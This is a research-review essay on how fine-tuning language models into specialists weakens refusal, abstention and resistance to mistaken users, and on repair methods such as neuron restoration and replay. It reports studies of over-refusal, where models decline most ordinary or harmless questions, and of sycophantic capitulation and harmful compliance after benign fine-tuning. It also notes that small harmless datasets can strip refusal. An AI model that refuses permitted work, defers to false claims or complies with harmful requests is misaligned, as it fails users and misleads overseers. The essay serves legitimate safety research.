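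A probe fitted to the specialist model shows only that the distinction is present somewhere in the model's internal states. A stricter test is to fit a probe to the general model and apply it unchanged to the specialist. If the probe still works, the specialist also represents the distinction in much the same way as the general model.

### Abstention after training on questions and answers

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on abstention. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and then tested it on FalseQA, where half the questions contain a false premise (one asks why human blood is colourless). The fine-tuned model abstained much less than the original.

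The fine-tuned model's internal states still separated the two kinds of question. Probes could tell them apart well at every layer, whether they were fitted to the fine-tuned model or fitted to the original and applied unchanged. Results were similar for LoRA and full fine-tuning. When the researchers then trained the model on examples that answer "I don't know" where appropriate, abstention recovered substantially within 60 training steps. They conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's expression of ignorance but left the underlying distinction intact.

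FalseQA comes close to testing whether a model defers to a user's claim, since a user who asks why blood is colourless needs correcting. But "colourless blood" is also an odd combination of words, and a probe could detect that oddness. The surviving separation therefore doesn't show that the model still distinguishes ordinary facts it has learned from ones it hasn't.

The quick recovery could also mean that sixty steps are enough to teach a model to say "I don't know" more often to everything, whether or not the old distinction survives. The published scores make it possible to check this.

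### Restoring selected neurons

Shi and colleagues' repair method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, returns part of the specialist model to its earlier state. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix. The method needs the original weights, 128 examples about abstention, and 128 examples from the specialist task.

It first estimates how much each neuron matters for each purpose, by averaging the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights:

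$$s = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right)^2\right]$$

The two estimates combine into a priority:

$$r = s_{\text{honesty}} \times \log\frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets a priority of about 5.5. One that scores 4 for both gets zero, because restoring it would probably harm the specialist skill. In each weight matrix, the half of the neurons with the highest priority become candidates for restoration.

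Next, the method measures how much fine-tuning changed the weights of the candidate neurons in each layer, relative to their original size, and selects the 40% of layers where they changed most. The candidates in those layers hold 20% of the weights, since they are half the neurons in 40% of the layers. The method restores these weights to their values before fine-tuning and leaves the rest unchanged.

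The restored neurons now work alongside neurons that fine-tuning has changed, so the layer doesn't produce its old outputs. A final step adjusts the restored weights to bring those outputs closer to the original ones on the abstention examples. If $X$ contains the layer's inputs for those examples, the quantity to reduce is

$$\lVert W_{\text{repaired}}X - W_{\text{original}}X \rVert^2$$

The size of the adjustment comes from a formula that uses the second derivatives of this quantity, so the model needs no further training. The whole repair took 3.9 minutes, compared with 8.8 for SFT on 5,000 abstention examples and 42.8 for DPO. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 30.65% to 30.30%.

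The researchers repeated the experiment with MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and the repair again left accuracy almost unchanged. But accuracy was only about 10%, so the model was hardly a competent medical specialist even before the repair.

### A good score for declining everything

Shi and colleagues judge a repair by two numbers. The gap is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, with recall $R$, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains:

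$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, and a model abstains on a share $u$ of the unanswerable ones and $a$ of the answerable ones, this becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{1+u+a}$$

A model that declines every question has $u = a = 1$ and scores 66.7%. FalseQA is balanced in this way. *Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?* (2023), which includes FalseQA in a larger benchmark, reports that it has 2,365 questions with false premises and 2,365 without.

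One of the methods Shi and colleagues compared with their own is rehearsal, a form of replay that mixes some "I don't know" examples into the specialist data. It scored 67.05 with a gap of only 2.28 points. From the F1 score and the gap $g$, one can work out both abstention rates:

$$u = \frac{F_1\,(1-g)}{2\,(1-F_1)}, \qquad a = u - g$$

For rehearsal, they come to about 99% and 97%. The model had learned to decline practically everything.

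A second benchmark, SelfAware, confirms this. *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,032 of SelfAware's 3,369 questions as unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score 46.9. Rehearsal scored 48.51. Shi and colleagues noticed rehearsal's poor gap and left the method out of a later comparison.

The other methods look worse under the same calculation than they do by F1 score. The last two columns of the table are estimates because the published scores are averages of three runs.

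| Model trained on HotpotQA | F1 on FalseQA | Gap | Abstains on false premises | Abstains on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 56.51 | 23.34 | 50% | 26% |
| Rehearsal | 67.05 | 2.28 | 99% | 97% |
| SFT on "I don't know" examples | 68.59 | 20.93 | 86% | 65% |
| DPO | 69.12 | 25.75 | 83% | 57% |
| Restored neurons | 68.30 | 17.60 | 89% | 71% |

On this test, the repaired model declines far more false-premise questions than the unrepaired one, but it also declines about 71% of ordinary questions, and the gap between the two rates is narrower than before the repair. The medical model's gap also narrowed on FalseQA, from 28.63 to 25.70 points.

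The repair did better elsewhere, widening the gap from 13.78 to 35.80 points on questions about invented concepts and also widening it on the other three benchmarks. Even on the invented-concept benchmark, the scores imply that abstention on ordinary questions about real concepts rose from about 10% to 46%. The results table omits the original model, so we can't tell how much of this caution existed before fine-tuning.

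SFT on "I don't know" examples brought abstention back in 60 steps. On FalseQA, this kind of training raised abstention by similar amounts on both kinds of question, so the fast recovery may be mostly a general increase in abstention. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that the distinction survived, and the probes are stronger evidence.

Other training for abstention has had the same side effect. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports on two models fine-tuned with Trust-Align. Correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3% in the smaller model and from 57.0% to 89.7% in the larger one, but both then attempted fewer than 44% of the answerable questions. When they did answer, they were about as accurate as before.

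The selected neurons also may not be special. Shi and colleagues restored randomly chosen neurons and then applied the same final adjustment. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the medical model's gap was 34.6 points without repair, 40.4 with random neurons and 46.2 with the selected ones. About half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which neurons were restored.

### Refusal in 138 fine-tuned models

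The largest study of this question concerns refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned models from eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used five harmless datasets: three of instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one of school maths problems (GSM8K) and one of medical exam questions (MedQA). Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples, and they repeated it with three seeds.

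Refusal counted as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among the seven chat models in the main experiment, fine-tuning weakened refusal in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 of 21 on Dolly and 15 of 21 on Code-Alpaca. Fine-tuning on maths weakened it in only one chat model, OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points, and fine-tuning on medical exam questions never weakened it.

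Training on medical content evidently doesn't have to weaken refusal. As in Li and colleagues' experiment with reformatted answers, the form of the training examples seems to matter more than their subject. Forgetting could still contribute, because the instruction datasets may also have changed the models more. Cao and colleagues found that internal states changed more in the models whose refusal weakened.

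Chance played a part too, since runs that differed only in their seed could differ by as much as 26 points in harmful compliance.

### Intact at the end of the request, weaker before the answer

Cao and colleagues fitted probes to each original chat model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They read the internal states at the last token of the user's request and again after the formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

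To compare models, they measured the distance between the probe's average scores for the two kinds of request, relative to the spread of the scores:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original's gives the share of the separation that remains.

| | End of the request | Just before the answer |
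|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened | 103% | 38% |
| Refusal kept | 101% | 87% |

These figures are medians, but the result for the end of the request holds for every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The lowest share at that point was 97%, and the AUROC was always at least 0.9987.

Just before the answer, the probe's scores for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. Where refusal had weakened, the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests typically fell to 53% of its original size, and the spread of scores grew by about 30%. With the original cut-off, the probe then missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. It still ranked nearly all harmful requests above the harmless ones, so the distinction had shrunk but not disappeared, even at this point.

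Across the 138 models, less separation remained before the answer in those whose harmful compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). The requests that a model complied with had also shifted further than those it still refused. There was no such relationship at the end of the request.

Some change before the answer is expected, since SFT trains the model on what comes next. As a control, the researchers fitted a probe to distinguish long requests from short ones, which has nothing to do with harm. Before the answer, this length probe kept 72% of its separation where refusal was intact and 58% where refusal had weakened. The harmfulness probe lost more separation than the length probe where refusal had weakened, and less where it was intact.

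The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them unusually easy to separate. On requests from new sources, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% before the answer. The separation still weakened less at the end of the request, but it was not fully intact there.

### Moving internal states between models

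Probes can't show whether the change before the answer causes the loss of refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that 100 harmless examples could raise compliance with harmful requests from almost nothing to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

They first converted the states at each layer into scores for possible next tokens, then compared the scores of tokens that typically open a refusal with those of tokens that open a compliant answer. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the refusal signal was still present. Its score rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose sooner and ended higher.

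Then they copied internal states between the original and fine-tuned models while both processed the same harmful request. The final layer had the largest effect on whether the receiving model was more likely to refuse or comply. This is causal evidence, but it is little help in locating where the change begins, because the final layer's state determines the next token almost by definition. Cao and colleagues' models that lost refusal began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

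Guo and colleagues also restored refusal with a few safety examples. Even without further training, making the model start its answer with a fixed, refusal-style opening cut harmful compliance by 50%. Both results fit the idea that the distinction survives, but a model forced to start this way might also refuse harmless requests. A lower rate of harmful compliance, like the F1 scores for abstention, is therefore convincing only alongside the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

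### Invented facts and displaced states

Another study of abstention seems to point the other way. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on facts that neither model could have known. These facts concerned invented authors, contracts between invented companies, and news events from after the models' training. They then asked 187 questions about other things that don't exist. The original models acknowledged that they didn't know. Human judges found no proper abstention after all the weights were fine-tuned, and found it in at most 15% of replies after LoRA.

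Shen and colleagues plotted the model's final-layer internal states at the last token of the input. Before fine-tuning, the states for questions about well-known facts were far from those for questions about invented companies and authors. After fine-tuning on the invented companies, the states for questions about the invented authors, which the model had never seen, were indistinguishable from those for questions it could answer. The researchers attribute the loss of abstention to this shift.

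The SEAT method limits it in two ways during training. It freezes a random 80% of the weights. It also copies each training example, replaces the subject's name with another invented name, and applies a KL penalty when the new model's predictions for the copy depart from the original model's. This penalises a model that learns the delivery address in one contract and then supplies an address for every other contract.

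With freezing and the penalty combined, the models properly declined to answer 95% to 100% of the questions about invented things and still learned the new facts. With Llama and the company data, freezing alone gave 81% and the penalty alone 63%. The models also answered well-known questions correctly 99% of the time, so unlike the rehearsal model, they weren't declining everything.

### Two positions or two kinds of damage

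These findings may not conflict, because the researchers looked in different places. Shen and colleagues read the last input token in the final layer, close to where Cao and colleagues also found that the separation shrinks. The state there largely determines the first word of the reply. If a model answers questions about invented authors as readily as questions about real ones, its states there are likely to look alike whatever happened earlier. Shi and colleagues probed all layers, but their main text doesn't specify which token they used.

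The methods also differ. A plot shows only a few of the thousands of directions in which a model's internal states can vary, so it can miss a distinction that survives in another direction. In the models with weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues found that some of the information had moved and some was gone. New probes fitted to these models recovered 67% of the separation just before the answer, compared with 38% for the frozen probes.

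Shen and colleagues also prove that abstention can't change much unless the final states on unknown questions move a long way, but a long move doesn't imply a large change in abstention. Where refusal weakened in Cao and colleagues' models, the states at the end of the request typically moved by about half the original distance between harmful and harmless requests, and the probe still separated the two kinds of request as well as before.

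The training data may still have caused a deeper loss in Shen and colleagues' models. A model trained on invented companies learns that questions about unfamiliar names have definite answers, which weakens the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that abstention depends on. HotpotQA and exam questions, by contrast, are mostly about real things. Fine-tuning a model on a hospital's own patient records would be closer to training it on invented companies, so the hospital's model might need more than a minor repair.

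Researchers could settle the matter with a frozen probe. They would fit it to the original Llama model, then apply it to Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned versions both at the end of the question and just before the answer. If the probe failed only at the later position, the accounts would be consistent. If it failed at both, learning new facts would have damaged a distinction that other fine-tuning leaves in place.

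### A readable distinction need not be a used one

Cao and colleagues warn that their probes show what information a model's states contain, not whether the model uses it. For example, in their control, a probe could tell long requests from short ones fairly well in the original models (AUROC 0.89 to 0.94), but there is no reason to think that length decides whether those models refuse.

It can also be unclear what a probe detects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A probe that separates real authors from invented ones may only be detecting familiar names. It might then fail when the model confuses one real drug with another, which is when a medical user most needs the model to admit doubt.

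The best evidence on contradicting users comes from general models. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Many of the attention heads that respond most strongly to a false statement on its own also respond most strongly when a user states a false belief. When Pandey disabled these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model evidently uses these heads to contradict users, which a probe alone couldn't show. Disabling them did not reliably have as large an effect in the largest models, perhaps because those have more components that can serve the same function.

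This signal persisted through later training that changed the models' behaviour. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, cut sycophancy tenfold, yet the shared heads remained. Pandey also used DPO to train two smaller models against sycophancy, which fell by 93% and 46%, and probes worked about as well as before. All of this training reduced sycophancy, so it is still unknown whether the signal also survives specialist training that makes a model more agreeable.

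Capitulation can also be detected in a model's internal activations. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) locates it in heads that attend to the user's disagreement, and reports that changing the activity of those heads can steer the behaviour. But a result for one kind of sycophancy may not apply to another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for agreement with false facts worked nearly as well on agreement with opinions in Gemma-3-12B, but their AUROC dropped by as much as 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B.

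None of these studies compares a general model with a specialist fine-tuned from it. To do so, researchers could train a probe on the general model to detect whether a user's claim is false, then apply it to the specialist without retraining it, both at the end of the claim and just before the reply. They would also have to measure deference and capitulation separately, and disable or restore the signal the probe detects to see whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

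### Whether a repair lasts

If fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour without erasing it, then training a specialist model to contradict users again may only suppress its habit of agreeing with them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* hints at this, since its models kept traces of a behaviour they no longer showed.

*I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, a researcher's blog post, describes one small test. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,236 deliberately sycophantic replies, then used DPO to train it to prefer honest ones. Capitulation rose from 26% to 60% after the fine-tuning and fell back to 26% after DPO. Deference to a suggested answer did not fully return to its original 39.3%, ending at 44.7%.

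The researcher then trained both the repaired model and the original on the sycophantic data. After five steps, the repaired model scored 0.280 on a measure of sycophancy, higher than the original's 0.255 after 50 steps. A probe fitted to the sycophantic model also worked slightly better on the repaired model than on the original (AUROC 0.677 against 0.611), though neither figure is high.

The comparison was a hard test of the repair because the repaired model had already been trained on the same sycophantic replies and started out more deferential than the original. Ordinary medical or legal data would not push a model towards agreement so directly. The comparison also covered only one model and one repair method, so it gives a reason to test for relapse but does not show how often relapse happens.

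A more realistic test would repair a specialist model, fine-tune it again on new data from its field, and measure deference, capitulation and abstention after each stage. Shi and colleagues' main experiments stop after the repair. Their method takes few enough resources to repeat after every update, but each repetition could also make the model decline more ordinary questions.

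## Whether mixing in general alignment data prevents the loss

A developer can try to prevent the damage, rather than repair it afterwards by restoring neurons, by mixing examples of good general behaviour into the specialist data. This is called replay. A hospital with 9,000 exam questions might add 1,000 conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests, admits ignorance or answers everyday questions well. The added answers can come from a public safety dataset or from the general model itself, which answers a set of prompts before the specialist training begins. Using the general model's answers is useful because developers rarely publish their safety training data.

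### What the mixing share controls

If $D$ is the specialist data, $R$ the replayed data and $r$ the share of replayed examples in the mixture, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr], \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) use this form in *GR-SAP*. The replayed part has a weight of 0.11 relative to the specialist part at a share of 10%, 0.43 at 30%, and 4 at 80%.

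The share of general alignment data in the mix determines how strongly it affects training, but its effect also depends on who wrote the answers. Since the SFT loss is a KL divergence plus a constant, replaying the general model's own answers amounts to adding a KL penalty on those prompts, in the form that heavily penalises completely losing an old behaviour. If another person or model wrote the answers, training moves the model towards that writer's behaviour, even where the general model behaved better.

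### Public safety text in three professional fields

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) tested replay on the kind of specialist data that companies might use. Paramkusham used LoRA to fine-tune TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on healthcare, legal or financial questions, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with three strategies meant to preserve safety. Each combination was run with three seeds on both a clean and a deliberately corrupted version of the dataset, for a total of 216 runs.

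The study measured refusal and truthfulness. Its truthfulness score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers in TruthfulQA. The paper calls this "factual calibration", but the score measures neither calibration nor sycophancy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean data changed it as follows:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | −0.007 | −0.004 | −0.020 |
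| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | −0.069 | −0.008 | −0.056 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | −0.026 | +0.022 | +0.021 |

Gemma started with the best score and lost the most. In healthcare and finance, it lost between 0.056 and 0.069, whether the data was clean or corrupted. Llama improved slightly in two fields. The same legal data had opposite effects on two models, so a developer can't predict the change from the field alone. The corrupted data contained misleading statements and some wrong labels, but these results differed from those with clean data by at most 0.01.

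To measure refusal, Paramkusham sent each model 200 harmful requests and counted a reply as compliance unless it opened with a common refusal phrase. TinyLlama refused none of them, even before fine-tuning. In the other two models, ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was from 1.5% to 11.8%, when Gemma was fine-tuned for healthcare.

An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama's refusals collapsed after legal training, with compliance at 70.2%. The scoring software searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed Llama's refusals, which used a curly one. Correcting this reduced the figure to 10.2%. Scoring by phrases can still count an off-topic reply as compliance.

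The replay runs mixed in answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which people chose the better of two replies. Truthfulness was almost the same with replay as with ordinary fine-tuning, so Gemma did not regain the truthfulness it had lost. Replay also raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 9.6 percentage points in Gemma and Llama, and by 44.7 points in Gemma's clean healthcare runs. Three of Gemma's finance runs, identical except for the seed, complied with 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests.

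The other two strategies didn't reduce compliance either. DPO on 5,000 pairs from the same collection had no effect because the model learned nothing from them, and its loss stayed near 0.693, the value for a model that can't tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. The last strategy trained a separate LoRA adapter on the safety text and merged it into the specialist model at half strength. Compliance rose by 1.3 points, and Gemma's truthfulness score fell by a further 0.038.

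The replay runs differed from the ordinary runs in other ways besides replay. In law and finance, they used more than 60,000 specialist examples instead of 15,000. That difference can't explain the healthcare result, where both kinds of run used the same 9,502 examples, but the healthcare replay runs made nearly three times as many weight updates.

The safety text itself is a more likely cause. When Paramkusham trained the models on HH-RLHF answers alone, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 24.5%, while TinyLlama's fell from 100% to 88%. Most of the chosen answers are helpful replies, and few are refusals. TinyLlama had refused nothing, so it could still learn some caution from them, but Gemma had refused nearly every harmful request and learned to comply more.

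### Whose answers the model replays

Fang and colleagues compared public datasets with answers from the model itself. They prompted each general model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. Another model checked the answers for harmful content, and the researchers had the unsafe ones rewritten as refusals. They mixed the result into five training sets covering maths, everyday reasoning and medical exam questions, with the added data making up 10% of each. The table gives the average percentage of harmful replies after fine-tuning.

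| Data mixed in | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Own answers, revised | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

Adding BeaverTails left three of the four models far less safe than adding no safety data. Adding Aegis helped three models but harmed OLMo 2, which was initially the safest. Adding the models' own revised answers helped all four. For OLMo 2, whose original safety data is public, the revised answers worked about as well as that data (0.50% against 0.60%). Accuracy on the specialist tasks usually fell by less than a point, although Mistral lost 4.2 points on the medical questions.

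The table understates how much revision matters. Replaying Llama's own answers without revision left an average of 5.91% of its replies harmful, hardly better than no replay. Removing the unsafe answers lowered this to 4.99%, and rewriting them as refusals lowered it to 0.58%. Unrevised answers can only hold a model near its starting point, so most of Llama's improvement came from refusals it would not have given on its own. Revision made little difference for OLMo 2, which gave few unsafe answers.

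This test counts only harmful replies. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) also counted unnecessary refusals. They trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding the same 500 safety examples to each set of 5,000. In one condition, the model learned to reproduce the answers in those examples. In another, it learned only to match the scores the original model gave each possible next token in the same text. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful.

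| Replay | Mistral complies with harmful | Mistral refuses harmless | Llama 3 complies with harmful | Llama 3 refuses harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| None | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supplied answers made Mistral much safer but also made it refuse two thirds of the harmless requests, much as the rehearsal model had declined almost every question. Matching the original model kept both models close to their starting behavior, so Mistral still readily helped with harmful requests and Llama still refused too often. Scores on the three specialist tasks were similar in every condition, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the difference.

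These results concern refusal, but matching the original model would presumably preserve any sycophancy it already had, as a KL penalty would.

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) provides the fairest comparison of replayed answers from different writers. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on new facts from biomedical articles or technical documents. Without replay, scores on five tests of general ability fell by an average of 28.1 points. When the researchers replayed 9,600 general instructions, scores fell by 7.5 points with the dataset's answers and 3.1 with the model's own, using the same prompts and loss function. All the versions learned roughly the same number of new facts. Part of the gap comes from one model, SmolLM3, whose score on a broad knowledge test dropped by 12 and 18 points with the dataset's answers.

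Shi, Kou and Zhou also tried a KL penalty on the specialist answers alone, but scores still fell by 20.6 points. Elcock and colleagues had more success with a penalty on training prompts, but their models learned full solutions to problems. Shi, Kou and Zhou's specialist answers averaged about 30 tokens, so the penalty had little text to act on. Their tests covered instruction-following, reasoning, knowledge, maths and programming, all of which resemble the replayed prompts, but not refusal, abstention or responses to a user who is wrong.

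### How much to mix in

Fang and colleagues give a theoretical limit on how much safety a model can lose. One part of the limit is proportional to $1/\lambda$, which suggests that more replay is safer. The rest depends on how closely the replayed requests and answers match the original safety data, and increasing the share of replayed data does not reduce it.

Adding more replay data sometimes led to more harmful replies. In one study that trained Llama 3 on school maths, increasing the share of replay data from 10% to 30% raised the rate of harmful replies on one test from 0.86% to 8.07%. The researchers suggest that too much added data makes the model drift in a new direction. *DataRx* (2026) reports a similar reversal in some tests, where a small amount of Aegis data greatly reduced harmful replies but larger amounts sometimes increased them. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless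 requests.

The share of replay data does not explain Paramkusham's results well. Replay made up 30% of the healthcare data, a level at which Fang and colleagues also saw problems. But it made up only about 7.5% of the finance data, and Gemma's compliance still rose sharply there.

Model size doesn't explain the results any better. Paramkusham's models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, but BeaverTails did at least as much harm to models with 7 and 8 billion. Replaying a model's own answers preserved general abilities in models not much larger than Gemma-2 2B. None of these studies varied size while keeping the model family, the data and the share of mixed-in data the same.

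Replay doesn't necessarily weaken the specialist skill, though that fear might lead a developer to avoid it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing in generic text helped models learn the new material. With the best proportion of generic text, models needed about a third less maths data to reach the same loss, but the saving for programming was small.

### Safety examples that miss the lost behaviour

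General safety data can also fail because it is unrelated to what went wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) describes four models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of good advice that would be bad in other contexts. One set of examples encouraged researchers to keep and share their data. The test questions were about what to do with sensitive data from the users of a mobile app. Another model judged 0.2% to 2.4% of the answers to be misaligned before fine-tuning, and 11.9% to 31.2% afterwards.

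Adding between 500 and 4,000 answers that a public dataset labels as safe left misalignment high in all four models, even when those answers made up 80% of the training data. Replacing them with as few as 50 good answers to privacy questions like those in the test brought the misalignment rate back to its original level.

The models' internal states suggest why. Questions about research data and questions about app users produced similar states in the original model, and training shifted both in similar ways. When the researchers made these states less similar during training, misalignment usually fell. Because a safety example about violence, for instance, produces a quite different state, it may not change how the model handles user data. The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so the effect may be weaker with ordinary specialist data. It still appeared,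 but was weaker, with 391 existing examples from Dolly.

General data has worked better against broader damage. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, induced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on harmful legal, medical, security or programming answers. Mixing in random examples from a general instruction dataset reduced this moderately, but made more of the replies incoherent. They got better results by choosing examples that a misaligned model finds much less likely than the original does. If an answer has loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$ under the original model and an average loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}}$ under several misaligned ones, its score is

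$$s = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, and one that both kinds of model find equally likely scores zero. Many of the top examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because they made replies to ordinary questions less coherent. A developer worried about sycophancy could rank examples in the same way, with deliberately sycophantic models in place of the misaligned ones, but Kaczér and colleagues did not try this.

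### The one test with a mistaken user

Of these studies, only *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, measured whether a model contradicts a user. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some training examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always right, so the assistant always agreed.

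The model became better at maths, but it also more often confirmed users' wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. The increase was largest in maths, but also appeared in questions about capital cities and medical advice. This is direct evidence that training examples in which no user is mistaken can teach a model to agree with users, although real specialist data would rarely contain such a high proportion of confirmations.

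To prevent this, the researchers mixed in examples of the assistant correcting users about capital cities. These examples are closer to the lost behaviour than general safety data is, but only corrections about divisors protected the model on divisor questions. A model that corrects users about capitals and agrees with them about arithmetic fits both sets of examples perfectly, so the training loss does not penalise it.

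Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy spreads evenly between fields, which suggested that a remedy might spread too. But they trained their models on openly sycophantic answers, which may teach a more general habit than answers that confirm true claims do.

Other uses of the same corrections looked more promising. One was a KL penalty towards the original model on the capital-city examples. Another, gradient projection, had the best balance between maths and resistance to false claims. It removes from each training step $g$ the part that lies along the gradient $a$ of the loss on the corrections:

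$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a$$

The remaining step is orthogonal to $a$, so to a first approximation it doesn't change the loss on the corrections. However, the results varied widely across six seeds, and the ranking of these methods is uncertain.

Safe LoRA, a method for preserving refusal, did poorly. It keeps weight changes in line with the difference between a chat model and its base model. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that this difference represents refusal well but not resistance to users' claims, because chat training may itself increase sycophancy. A method that works for refusal may therefore fail to reduce sycophancy, or even help preserve it.

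Where the mixed-in answers come from and how closely they match the lost behaviour explain the conflicting results better than the mixing share or the size of the model. A useful next experiment would be to fine-tune one general model on ordinary medical questions and, in separate runs, mix in its own original answers to three kinds of prompt: general requests, mistaken claims about other subjects, and mistaken medical claims. Researchers would hold the share at 10% and measure deference and capitulation on new medical questions, as well as how often the model disputes a user who is right. If only the answers to mistaken medical claims preserved the original behaviour, developers would need to prepare separate replay data for each field.

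## Training a specialist model to disagree

Replaying a general model's own answers can preserve its willingness to contradict users but can't increase it. To increase it, a developer has to write examples in which the assistant disagrees or admits that it doesn't know. These examples take little effort to write, and a few hundred can greatly change a model's behaviour on similar questions. It is less certain that the model will also disagree on other questions, or still agree with a user who is right.

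### Opinions that don't predict the answer

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, set the pattern for this kind of data. They took 17 public collections of labelled text and turned the labels into claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with a claim, regardless of whether it was true. The model was meant to learn that

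$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim}, \text{opinion}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim})$$

Copying the professor doesn't help the model predict the answer, and neither does opposing the professor.

This training works only if the model can correctly classify the claims as true or false, because otherwise the supplied answers look random. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims without the user's opinion and dropped the claims it got wrong. When they skipped this step, a Google model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically.

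The test of deference used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, the models almost always rejected these sums when no user gave an opinion, but tended to accept them when the user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them either way, although the new training data contained no maths. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, came to accept every false sum. It may have been guessing from the start, in which case the filter kept only the examples it had got right by chance. Every sum in the test was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%, though the true claims in the training data should have discouraged that habit.

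### Letters about two names for one drug

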